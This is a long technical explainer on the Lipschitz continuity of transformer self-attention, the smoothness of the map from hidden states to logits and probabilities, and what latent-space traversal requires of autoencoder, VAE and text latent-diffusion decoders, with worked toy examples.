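# Lipschitz continuity of self-attention and the smoothness of the map from hidden states to outputs

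## Transformers, hidden states and Lipschitz constants

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each token position has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds an update to it. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes.

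The Lipschitz continuity of self-attention and the smoothness of the map from hidden states to outputs both matter when someone edits a hidden state by hand. Researchers who work with autoencoders (networks that compress an image or a sentence into a vector and then rebuild it) often move that vector step by step and watch the rebuilt output change gradually. Whether the same technique works on the hidden states of a language model depends, among other things, on how sharply the output of the rest of the network changes after a small step. Self-attention, the transformer's best-known component, has no upper limit on that sharpness over the space of all possible inputs, but this does not by itself mean the technique must fail. The reason lies in which functions are involved and what exactly a Lipschitz constant measures.

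### One prompt, from text to logits

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the prompt "refund order please" as a running example. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding. Hydari and Iqbal use vectors of length two so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. Real embeddings are much longer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a recent model from Meta with 52 layers and vectors of length 6,656 (the hidden dimension, $d$).

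Each layer contains an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. Neither overwrites the vector it starts from; each computes an update and adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps for position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X^{l-1}_{\le i}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

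The vector $x_i^l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) unrolls this sum over the whole network, writing a hidden state as the starting embedding plus every update that earlier sublayers added at that position. An edit to a hidden state partway through the network stays in the sum through the final layer and also changes what every later sublayer computes.

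Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, the model normalises the vector. The common recipe today is RMSNorm, which Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, write as

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{|x|}\sqrt{d},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the vector and $\gamma$ is a learned list of scaling factors, one per coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The original transformer normalised after each addition, whereas current models mostly do it before each sublayer. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a fully auditable training run, keeps that placement and normalises a second time inside attention. One consequence is easy to miss. If someone doubles the length of a hidden state without turning it, the next sublayer receives the same input as before (apart from a tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero). Only the direction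 gets through. Length still counts in the sum, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of one position's query with every available key, divides by the square root of the query length, and passes the results through softmax, a function that exponentiates each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. These are the attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

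$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

In the toy prompt, "please" has the query (1, 0), and its dot products with the three keys are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. After scaling and softmax, the weights are about 31 percent for "refund", 44 percent for "order" and 25 percent for "please" itself. Averaging the three values with those weights gives roughly (0.50, 0.44). Muse Glimmer runs 32 such query heads in parallel in every layer. The hidden states determine both the values and the weights on them, so a small edit to one hidden state changes both.

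Models that generate text mask out later positions, so the hidden state at "refund" cannot depend on "please". Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the scores at this position determine the next token.

The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d$. Many recent models, including Muse Glimmer, use a gated version called SwiGLU, which computes two projections of the same vector, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two entry by entry.

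After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W_U$ by the last position's vector $h$ and adding a bias $b$ gives the logits $z = W_U h + b$, one raw score per candidate token. Hydari and Iqbal's toy model has four candidates, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. With $h = (1.0, 0.5)$, the logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

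### Three things "output" can mean

People use "a model's output" to mean several things. The first is the logits, a list of real numbers that vary continuously with the hidden state.

Softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution, the second meaning. In the toy case the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the largest rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. The distribution also varies continuously with the hidden state at any temperature above zero.

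Generated text is the third, and it changes in jumps. A decoding rule picks one token, the model appends it to the prompt, and the calculation repeats. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, sometimes only among the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or among the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p). No token lies halfway between "know" and "have", so as the logits shift, the chosen token stays the same until it switches to another. This also happens in any single sampled run, because with the random draws held fixed, the token changes when a boundary between two probabilities crosses the drawn number. The probability of any given continuation under sampling does vary continuously, because it is a product of next-token probabilities.

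Rounding differences alone can make a model's output jump to a different word. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on the same questions with greedy decoding and varied only the graphics cards, their number and the batch size. These choices change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so the rounding. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. This shift of about three points changed the chosen word, and the two answers diverged from there.

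Such switches are common. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four drafted tokens in one pass, instead of greedily decoding one at a time, changed the text within 128 tokens for 90 of 150 prompts. A single rounding step could have reversed the order of the two highest logits at 5.6 percent of positions on a set of school mathematics problems, and at about one in ten positions on two sets of science questions.

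*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) gives the matching guarantee that greedy decoding picks the same token if no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$ and the top logit leads every other by more than $2\epsilon$. This holds because the top logit can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and any other can rise by at most $\epsilon$. Once a single token differs, the two runs have different inputs and the guarantee no longer applies.

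None of these experiments deliberately edited a hidden state, and different wording need not mean a different answer. For one small reasoning model, Yuan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across hardware set-ups was about 9 points on one set of competition problems and only about 1 point on another. Still, whether a model's output changes smoothly depends on which output is meant. A single generated text cannot change smoothly under any architecture, because text is made of discrete tokens. The question is more interesting for logits and distributions, or for the meaning of the text, although there is no agreed way to measure distance between meanings.

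### Continuous, differentiable, Lipschitz

A function is continuous at a point if its output stays within any chosen tolerance of its value there, as long as the input is close enough to that point. Continuity does not specify how close the input must be. A function is differentiable at a point if it looks like a linear map there when magnified enough. For a function of one variable, the slope of that map is the derivative.

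Lipschitz continuity does supply a figure. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, use the standard definition: a function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if some number $K \ge 0$ satisfies

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, or the global Lipschitz constant if the inequality must hold over the entire input space. If no finite $K$ works over that whole space, the function is not globally Lipschitz. A Lipschitz function is always continuous, because its output stays within a given tolerance as long as the input changes by no more than that tolerance divided by $K$. But a continuous function need not be Lipschitz, even if it has only one variable.

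| Function | Continuous | Differentiable | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | yes | yes | 3 |
| $\tanh x$ | yes | yes | 1 |
| absolute value of $x$ | yes | not at 0 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ for $x \ge 0$ | yes | only for $x > 0$ | none |
| $e^x$ | yes | infinitely often | none |
| $e^x$ for $0 \le x \le 10$ | yes | infinitely often | about 22,026 |

The square root function fails the Lipschitz condition only near 0, where the ratio of output change to step size grows without limit as the step shrinks. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output by 0.01, a hundred times the step, and moving from 0 to 0.000001 raises it by a thousand times the step. The exponential function is smooth everywhere, but it gets steeper without limit as the input increases. A step of 0.1 from 0 adds about 0.105 to the output, and the same step from 10 adds about 2,300, so no single $K$ works for every starting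 point.

The word "smooth" is ambiguous about this difference. Mathematicians often reserve it for functions that have derivatives of every order, such as $e^x$. In machine learning it more often means that a function changes slowly, and Castin and colleagues use it this way in the title of a paper about Lipschitz constants. The absolute value function is smooth only in the second sense, because it has a corner at zero but its output never changes by more than its input does.

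### Steepness at a point: the Jacobian

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates and so do the logits, so one slope will not do. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the partial derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ tells how fast output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For a very small step $v$ from the point $x$, the output moves by about $J_f(x)\,v$. Some directions produce a large movement and others almost none. The operator norm of the Jacobian, $\|J_f(x)\|$, is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and it equals the local Lipschitz constant at $x$. The global constant is the supremum of the local ones:

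$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_x \|J_f(x)\|.$$

If the Jacobian norms grow without limit as $x$ ranges over the space, no global constant exists.

With Euclidean length, the operator norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. The map from $h$ to the logits is linear, so its Jacobian is $W_U$ at every point. The toy unembedding matrix has rows (2, 1), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0), and its singular values are about 2.80 and 0.80. A step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction therefore moves the logits by 0.28, and a perpendicular step of the same length moves them by 0.08.

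The next step is softmax, whose Jacobian, $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, depends only on the output probabilities $p$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, although many papers had used 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the same value in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. At temperature $T$ the constant becomes $1/(2T)$, so the map from logits to probabilities is not steep at ordinary temperatures but becomes arbitrarily steep as $T$ approaches zero, where sampling turns into greedy choice. The map is steepest when two candidates split nearly all the probability almost evenly, which is close to the case of "know" and "have".

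### Bounded inputs, stacked layers and the choice of norm

The last row of the table above is an example of a general fact. A continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on every set that is compact (bounded, with its edges included) and convex (containing the straight segment between any two of its points). The Jacobian norm varies continuously, so it has a maximum, $M$, on a compact set. As the input moves along the segment from $x$ to $y$, the output moves at most $M$ times as far, so the outputs at $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $M\|x-y\|$. Kim and colleagues point out that this covers dot-product self-attention as soon as its inputs have a bounded range. This does not limit how large $M$ can be. For example, the exponential function on the interval from 0 to 10 has a Lipschitz constant of about 22,026.

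That argument requires convexity. Castin and colleagues equate the Lipschitz constant on a set with the supremum of the Jacobian norms for any open connected set, which is too general. For example, on a thin horseshoe-shaped region, a function that measures distance along the bend has a slope close to 1 everywhere, but the two tips nearly touch while their values differ by the length of the horseshoe. Luo and colleagues rightly require a convex domain before equating the constant with the supremum. The error doesn't affect the bounds of Castin and colleagues, which concern solid balls. But convexity matters for normalised hidden states because they lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, and a straight line between two points on that surface passes through the inside.

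For functions applied one after another, the constants multiply:

$$\text{Lip}(g \circ f) \le \text{Lip}(g)\,\text{Lip}(f).$$

If $f$ stretches a step by at most 3 and $g$ by at most 2, applying one after the other stretches it by at most $3 \times 2 = 6$. When functions are added, their constants add, so a residual block, which returns $x + \phi(x)$, has a constant of at most $1 + \text{Lip}(\phi)$. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value. For activation functions, which networks apply entry by entry, Luo and colleagues list constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh and about 1.13 for GELU. Gated feed-forward layers have no global constant because they multiply two projections of the input. The product grows roughly with the square of the input, and the slope of $x^2$, like that of $e^x$, is unbounded.

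These rules give upper limits that are often far too high. In the toy model, multiplying the constants for the unembedding (2.80) and softmax (0.5) gives a limit of 1.40 for the map from hidden state to probabilities, but the local constant calculated directly at $h = (1.0, 0.5)$ is about 0.36. The product would be exact only if the first function's steepest direction fed into the second's steepest direction, at the point where the second is steepest. The gap widens with depth. Muse Glimmer's 52 layers contain 104 residual blocks, and if every sublayer had a constant of 0.1, the product rule would give a limit of $1.1^{104}$, or about 20,000, even though the real network might not amplify a small step at all.

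Every figure so far also depends on the norm used to measure distance. Besides Euclidean length (the 2-norm), authors use the sum of the absolute entries (the 1-norm) and the largest absolute entry (the ∞-norm). The toy unembedding matrix has a constant of 2.80 in the 2-norm, 4.5 in the 1-norm and 3 in the ∞-norm. The differences grow in high dimensions. For example, a change of 0.01 in each of 6,656 coordinates has size 0.01 in the ∞-norm and about 0.82 in the 2-norm. For vectors with a fixed number of entries, the choice of norm affects the size of a constant but not whether one exists. Softmax is unusual because Nair's constant of one half holds for every $p$-norm. For other functions, two published constants are comparable only if they refer to the same norm.

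### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

If a function has constant $K$, a step of length $\delta$ moves its output by at most $K\delta$. Combined with the rule about logit gaps, this gives a limited guarantee about text. In the toy model the leading logit is ahead by 1.15, and a step of length $\delta$ moves each logit by at most $2.80\,\delta$, so no step shorter than about 0.2 can change the greedy choice. The true threshold is about five times that distance, because the hidden state has to move a full unit, to (0, 0.5), before the logit for asking for clarification equals the logit for looking up the order. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes Lipschitz continuity as quantifying "worst-case sensitivity", which can be much higher than typical sensitivity.

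A Lipschitz constant also means little without a scale. Measuring the same inputs in units ten times as large makes the constant ten times as large, although the function is the same. A constant of 1,000 is harmless if all the hidden states of interest lie within a thousandth of one another. If they lie far apart, even a constant of 1 allows the output to change completely. A function with no global constant can still be smooth in a particular region. The exponential function has no global constant, for example, but its slope never exceeds 2.72 between 0 and 1.

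A Lipschitz constant also does not guarantee that the output changes evenly along a path. The function tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but as its input goes from −10 to 10, 96 percent of the total change in output happens between −2 and 2, the middle fifth of the range. Over twenty equal steps, the output would barely change at first, then switch abruptly, then barely change again. The Lipschitz condition allows this because it sets a maximum rate of change but no minimum.

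The definition of a Lipschitz constant does not depend on what the outputs mean. A function that returns the same sentence for every input has a constant of 0, the lowest possible, yet moving through its input space reveals nothing. A network could also have a small constant while turning a path between two hidden states into incoherent text, if the word probabilities changed very slowly along the path.

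## What latent-space traversal assumes about a decoder

Traversal is easiest to follow in an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, into a latent vector $z$, also called the code. The decoder $g$ turns the code into an output $g(z)$, and training adjusts both networks until $g(z)$ resembles $x$. The code usually has far fewer entries than the input, so the encoder has to compress it.

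A traversal moves the code in small steps and decodes each point. The path can follow a single coordinate or the straight line between the codes of two real inputs:

$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used an ordinary sentence autoencoder to decode points along a straight line between the codes of "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". The two ends decoded correctly, but a point in between came out as "horses are to buy any groceries". Reconstruction training evaluates the decoder only at the codes of training sentences, so it does not constrain the output at points between them.

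### Coverage, bounded change, completeness

Traversal works only if the decoder satisfies three assumptions along the path. The first is coverage, which means that every point on the path decodes to something sensible, such as a plausible picture or a coherent sentence. The groceries path does not meet this assumption.

Bounded change means that small steps cause small changes in the output. Between any two points on the path, the decoder has to satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a $K$ small enough for the step size in use. If two codes lie 20 units apart and the path between them is divided into 40 equal steps, a $K$ of 2 limits the change in the output to at most 1 per step. The condition doesn't have to hold in the rest of the latent space.

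Completeness means that the moved vector alone determines the output. If the output also depends on something else, such as a second vector, the words the decoder has already produced or a random draw, then moving $z$ may have little effect, and the output may change while $z$ stays the same.

A decoder that outputs the same sentence for every code would satisfy all three assumptions. Reconstruction training normally rules out such a decoder because it cannot reproduce every input, but text models can still end up with one.

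### What variational training adds

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each input a small cloud of codes instead of a point. It outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$, and training draws a code at random from the corresponding normal distribution before passing it to the decoder. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from a fixed distribution called the prior. With a standard normal prior the penalty is

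$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The KL penalty is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean alone to 3 raises the penalty to 4.5, and shrinking the standard deviation alone to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor β.

The prior promotes coverage by penalizing codes that lie far from the origin. This packs the clouds of codes around the origin, where they overlap and leave less empty space. The random draw promotes bounded change, because the decoder has to rebuild the same input from every point in that input's cloud. Completeness comes from the architecture. As Bowman and colleagues note, early image VAEs generated each pixel independently given the code, so any dependence between pixels had to go through the code.

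### From noise to a penalty on steepness

The effect of the noise can be worked out with a little calculus. Add noise $\epsilon$ to a code, with mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each coordinate, independently. For small noise, the decoder's output moves by about $J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at $z$. Write $r = x - g(z)$ for the residual, the error that remains without noise. Then

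$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(z+\epsilon)\|^2 \approx \|r\|^2 - 2\,r^\top J\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon] + \mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + s^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of $J$'s squared entries. It is never smaller than the operator norm, so keeping it small also limits the local Lipschitz constant. Training with noisy codes therefore resembles training with clean codes plus a penalty on steepness.

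This omits another term of order $s^2$ that comes from the decoder's curvature. The term equals $-s^2$ times the sum, over outputs, of each output's residual times its total curvature. It is negligible when the residuals are small, which happens when the decoder reconstructs the input well. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, drop the same term because the curvature is zero almost everywhere in piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. For other activations, they assume it is small.

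The linear case needs no approximation. Let $g(z) = 10z$ and let the noise be $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability. The output is off by 1 either way, so the noise adds $0.1^2 \times 10^2 = 1$ to the squared error. With a slope of 1, it would add only 0.01.

The noise penalty on the decoder's slope constrains a traversal only if the distance between codes is also limited. Otherwise, the encoder can spread its codes ten times as far apart while the decoder divides its slope by ten. The penalty then falls by a factor of 100, but a traversal from one input to another passes through the same outputs as before. In a VAE, the $\mu^2$ term limits the distance by adding a penalty of 0.5 for each code at $\pm 1$ and 50 for each code at $\pm 10$.

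A VAE also chooses its own noise level, since the encoder outputs $\sigma$. Kumar and Poole solve for the best choice. For a decoder with one latent coordinate, slope $J$ and a loss of half the squared error, it is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1 + J^2/\beta}.$$

At a slope of 10 and β = 1, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, the value in the linear example. The noise shrinks as the decoder gets steeper. Substituting the formula back into the loss leaves a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln(1 + J^2/\beta)$, which is 2.3 at slope 10 and 3.0 at slope 20. This penalty grows much more slowly than the one under fixed noise, which quadruples when the slope doubles. Kumar and Poole recover the familiar $\tfrac12\|J\|_F^2$ as a first-order simplification, but they call it crude, and it holds only for slopes below $\sqrt\beta$. At slope 10 it would give 50 instead of 2.3.

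They tested the theory on images. On handwritten digits, the VAE loss and its noise-free approximation stayed close over a wide range of β but diverged as β grew. On face photographs, models trained on a noise-free version of the loss produced samples about as good as those from ordinary β-VAEs. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) later generalised the formula for the best noise level to decoders with other output variances.

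Text changes the calculation, because a text decoder outputs probabilities and trains on the log-probability of the right word. Kumar and Poole's general formula covers this case too. For a decoder that produces logits with Jacobian $J$ and word probabilities $p$, noise adds roughly

$$\tfrac{s^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\!\left(J^\top\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\right)$$

to the loss. The matrix in the middle is the Jacobian of softmax, and it shrinks to zero as one word takes all the probability. So wherever the decoder is confident of the right word, steep logits cost almost nothing. Noise can thus produce a decoder that repeats the same text over a wide region and then switches quickly, which bounded change in the sense of gradual change would not allow.

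### How text VAEs fall short

Bowman and colleagues built one of the first VAEs for sentences, using recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time. Their decoder received the earlier words of the sentence as well as the code. Earlier words predict the next one very well, and in most training runs the encoder learned to produce the same distribution for every sentence, equal to the prior, with a KL penalty of zero. The decoder made no use of the code and worked as an ordinary language model. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains that the loss favours this result, known as posterior collapse, because if the decoder can rebuild the sentence without the code, the encoder avoids the whole penalty by putting no information there.

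After a collapse, completeness fails when the decoder samples, because the variation in its output comes from the random draws and not from $z$. Under greedy decoding, completeness holds only trivially, because the decoder produces the same sentence for every $z$.

As remedies, Bowman and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty gradually from zero and hid some of the earlier words from the decoder during training. On a standard newspaper corpus, the resulting model had a total loss of 101 per sentence, compared with 100 for an ordinary recurrent model. The KL penalty, a rough measure of the information in the code, made up only 2 of the 101. Hiding all the earlier words raised the KL penalty to 15 out of a total loss of 125, compared with 135 for an ordinary model with the same restriction. The decoder then relied much more on the code, but its samples were no longer plausible English,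 and one contained the phrase "some of of of". At least for decoders of that kind, a more complete code came with less fluent output.

When only some of the words were hidden, traversal did work. A path between two random codes started at "i want to talk to you" and ended at "she did n't want to be with him", and every sentence along it was grammatical. The path also went from "i want to be with you" to "i do n't want to be with you" in a single step. Whether that change is small depends on the measure, because it adds only two words but reverses the meaning.

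The prior describes where codes should lie overall, but the decoder trains only on codes that the encoder produces for real sentences. In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) argue that text editing goes wrong because of the vacant space between these codes. They trained a β-VAE with an 80-dimensional code on restaurant reviews and found one coordinate that predicted positive or negative sentiment with about 75 percent accuracy. Changing only this coordinate by one standard deviation gave the desired sentiment in 27 percent of cases, with a score of 27.9 for word overlap with the original (BLEU, out of 100). Two standard deviations gave 57 percent and 11.7. Moving to the most extreme value in the training data gave 88 percent, but overlap fell to 4.6, and a complaint about pizza toppings turned into praise for the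 service. That extreme value had occurred in training, but not in combination with the review's other 79 coordinates.

The shifted codes also landed where real codes are rare, and more so the further they moved. A topological analysis of the codes found a single connected region for a VAE trained on images and many separate pieces for the one trained on text. These findings fit the explanation but do not prove it, because a decoder might still handle the gaps well. Xu and colleagues provided better evidence by confining part of the code to a small triangle and adding a loss term that spreads training sentences across it. Edits then reached the desired sentiment 60 percent of the time, with an overlap of 33.7. Without the spreading term, success dropped to 12 percent. The modified model also used pretrained word vectors, which may explain some of its lead over the original VAE, but the drop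 from 60 to 12 percent suggests that coverage matters.

### Text latents built for smoothness

Latent diffusion has revived interest in smooth text codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data and generates new data by starting from pure noise and denoising it in steps. In latent diffusion, the data are codes, and a decoder turns the finished code into text. Generated codes are never quite like real ones, so the decoder has to tolerate errors.

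*Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* (Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues, 2025) describes Cosmos, a text autoencoder that compresses the hidden states of BERT, a frozen pretrained language model, into a short list of vectors. When trained only with a word-prediction loss, the autoencoder could rebuild 512 tokens perfectly from 16 vectors, but a diffusion model trained on such vectors produced poor text.

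In addition to that loss, Cosmos trains the decoder to rebuild BERT's hidden states, using a squared-error loss. During training, it either blanks out 30 percent of those hidden states or mixes them with Gaussian noise, and the autoencoder must recover the clean versions. It also sets 40 percent of the entries in each latent vector to zero. The team measured quality with Mauve, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of real ones (higher is better, up to 100), and with perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns the text a high probability. On short stories, Mauve rose from 29.4 with the word loss alone to 46.4 with the hidden-state loss, 58.6 with blanking, 76.7 with noise and 83.6 with the zeroed entries. Perplexity fell from 71.5 to 30.2. The gains were much smaller in absolute terms on Wikipedia text, where Mauve rose from 5.6 to 11.2.

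A VAE-style prior improved perplexity only from 33.6 to 32.6 at its best weight, 0.01, and raised it to 677 at a weight of 1. Meshchaninov and colleagues say the gain was small because the decoder could already tolerate noise.

They tested that tolerance by adding noise of standard deviation 1 to the codes of real texts, and the decoder still returned almost the original words. Across $16 \times 768$ entries, such noise has a length of about 111. Two unrelated codes lie about 157 apart if each entry has unit variance, as it does in the codes that the diffusion model receives. But in 12,288 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of any particular other text, so the result is weak evidence that the decoder would tolerate a step of the same length towards another text.

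Meshchaninov and colleagues interpolated between the latent codes of 1,000 random pairs of texts. Perplexity rose towards the midpoint for both autoencoders, but much faster for the one trained with only the word loss. The diffusion model processed each interpolated code before it was decoded, so the result reflects both the diffusion model and the decoder.

A successor from the same group trains the autoencoder and the diffusion model at the same time. Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, start from the hidden states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and add Gaussian noise to the code before it enters the decoder. They varied the amount:

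| Noise on the code (standard deviation) | Perplexity | Mauve | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702.2 | 0.6 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 288.9 | 3.3 | 4.23 |
| 1.0 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 4.23 |
| 2.0 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 4.24 |
| 3.0 | 66.3 | 89.1 | 4.25 |
| 4.0 | 38.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| Real text | 25.7 | 100 | 4.27 |

More noise also made the point halfway between two random codes decode to more fluent text, until at a noise level of 4.0 the decoder could no longer recover its input and the model produced repetitive text. The trained model with that much noise had the lowest perplexity, so perplexity cannot be the only measure of smoothness.

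Adding noise was not enough by itself. In one comparison, Meshchaninov and colleagues trained the autoencoder with noise of 3.0, froze the encoder, and only then trained the diffusion model. Perplexity was 152.3, no better than the 149.7 they got by using GPT-2's own hidden states as codes. Joint training brought it down to 66.3. The rescaling argument suggests why. They observe that the reconstruction loss favors larger codes, which make the noise harmless, while the diffusion loss favors smaller ones. Joint training therefore limits the size of the codes, as the prior does in a VAE.

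The reconstruction loss also mattered, since computing it on words instead of hidden states lowered Mauve from 81.7 to 15.1. A loss on words forces the encoder to keep the codes of all texts clearly apart, whereas a squared-error loss on hidden states lets the decoder return an average when two codes are close, provided that their hidden states are close too.

Other recent papers report noise tolerance in their own units. In *DiLaDiff* (2026), the decoder recovers tokens reliably up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.8, after which accuracy drops steeply. Accuracy declines more gradually in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), where a text VAE still reconstructs text with about 92 percent accuracy at a moderate noise level. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026), which builds on Gemma 3, reports good reconstruction up to a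 noise level of 0.5 and warns that the same absolute noise disturbs smaller-scale codes more. These thresholds therefore can't be used to rank the decoders.

The word "smooth" raises a wider problem in this literature, because the tests used to support it don't measure how fast text changes along a path. Fluency at interpolated points tests coverage, and recovery under noise tests whether the output stays the same near a real code. The steep drop in *DiLaDiff* is at least compatible with a decoder that is flat near real codes and abrupt further out.

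### What next-token training leaves out

An ordinary language model trains on the log-probability of the next token, and the only hidden states that enter this loss are those that real text produces. The loss contains no prior over hidden states. Normalisation fixes the length of the vector that each sublayer receives, up to learned scaling, but does not determine which directions occur. Training usually adds no noise to the hidden states either, although some models use dropout, which sets random entries to zero. Without noise, the loss does not measure what happens a small step away from a real hidden state, so it does not explicitly penalise the Jacobian of the layers above. Those layers also receive input from other positions through attention. The network may still be smooth around its hidden states, but training does not directly reward this.

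## Why dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Training does not directly limit how steep the network is, but the architecture might. Linear layers and common activation functions each have a finite Lipschitz constant, but Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention, as a map from a list of input vectors to a list of output vectors, has no global Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm. The core of the proof is a short calculation that is easiest to follow when each token is a single number.

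### The calculation with one number per token

Take $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each a single number, and one attention head. The query and the key are each the token multiplied by a weight, and $a$ is the product of those two weights. Kim and colleagues set aside the value and output matrices, which are linear and only transform the result afterwards. The output at position $i$ is then a weighted average of the tokens:

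$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

Now differentiate $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$. The token at position $i$ enters the formula as a value, as a key and as a query, and the derivative has one term for each:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \underbrace{P_{ii}}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{a P_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i - f_i)}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{a\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}x_j^2 - f_i^2\Big)}_{\text{query}}.$$

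The query term matters most. Changing the query changes every score, with the score for token $j$ changing at the rate $a x_j$. Softmax turns this into a change in weight at the rate $P_{ij}(a x_j - a f_i)$. Multiplying by $x_j$ and summing over all tokens gives the expression in the large brackets, which is the variance of the tokens when token $j$ is drawn with probability $P_{ij}$.

This variance can be tiny even when the tokens lie far apart, because nearly all the weight may sit on one of them. Setting $x_i = 0$ rules that out. Every score at position $i$ becomes $a \cdot 0 \cdot x_j = 0$, so softmax gives each token the same weight, $1/N$. The key term vanishes, and what remains is

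$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + a\,\text{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N),$$

where the variance is now the ordinary one. The other tokens can spread as far apart as one likes while $x_i$ stays at zero, so the derivative can exceed any limit in size. The operator norm of a Jacobian is at least as large as each of its entries, so the norms are unbounded too and no global constant exists.

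### Three tokens

Let $a = 1$ and let the tokens be 0, $s$ and $-s$. Their variance is $2s^2/3$, so the slope at the first position is $2s^2/3 + 1/3$. The table also shows the output after the first token moves from 0 to 0.1 while the others stay fixed. Before the move, the output is 0 in every row.

| $s$ | Slope at the start | Output after the step | Output change divided by step |
|---|---|---|---|
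| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 6,667 | almost 100 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, each token starts with a third of the weight, so 10 and −10 cancel and the average is 0. After the step, the scores are 0.01, 1 and −1. Softmax turns these into weights of about 25, 66 and 9 percent, and the average moves to 5.8.

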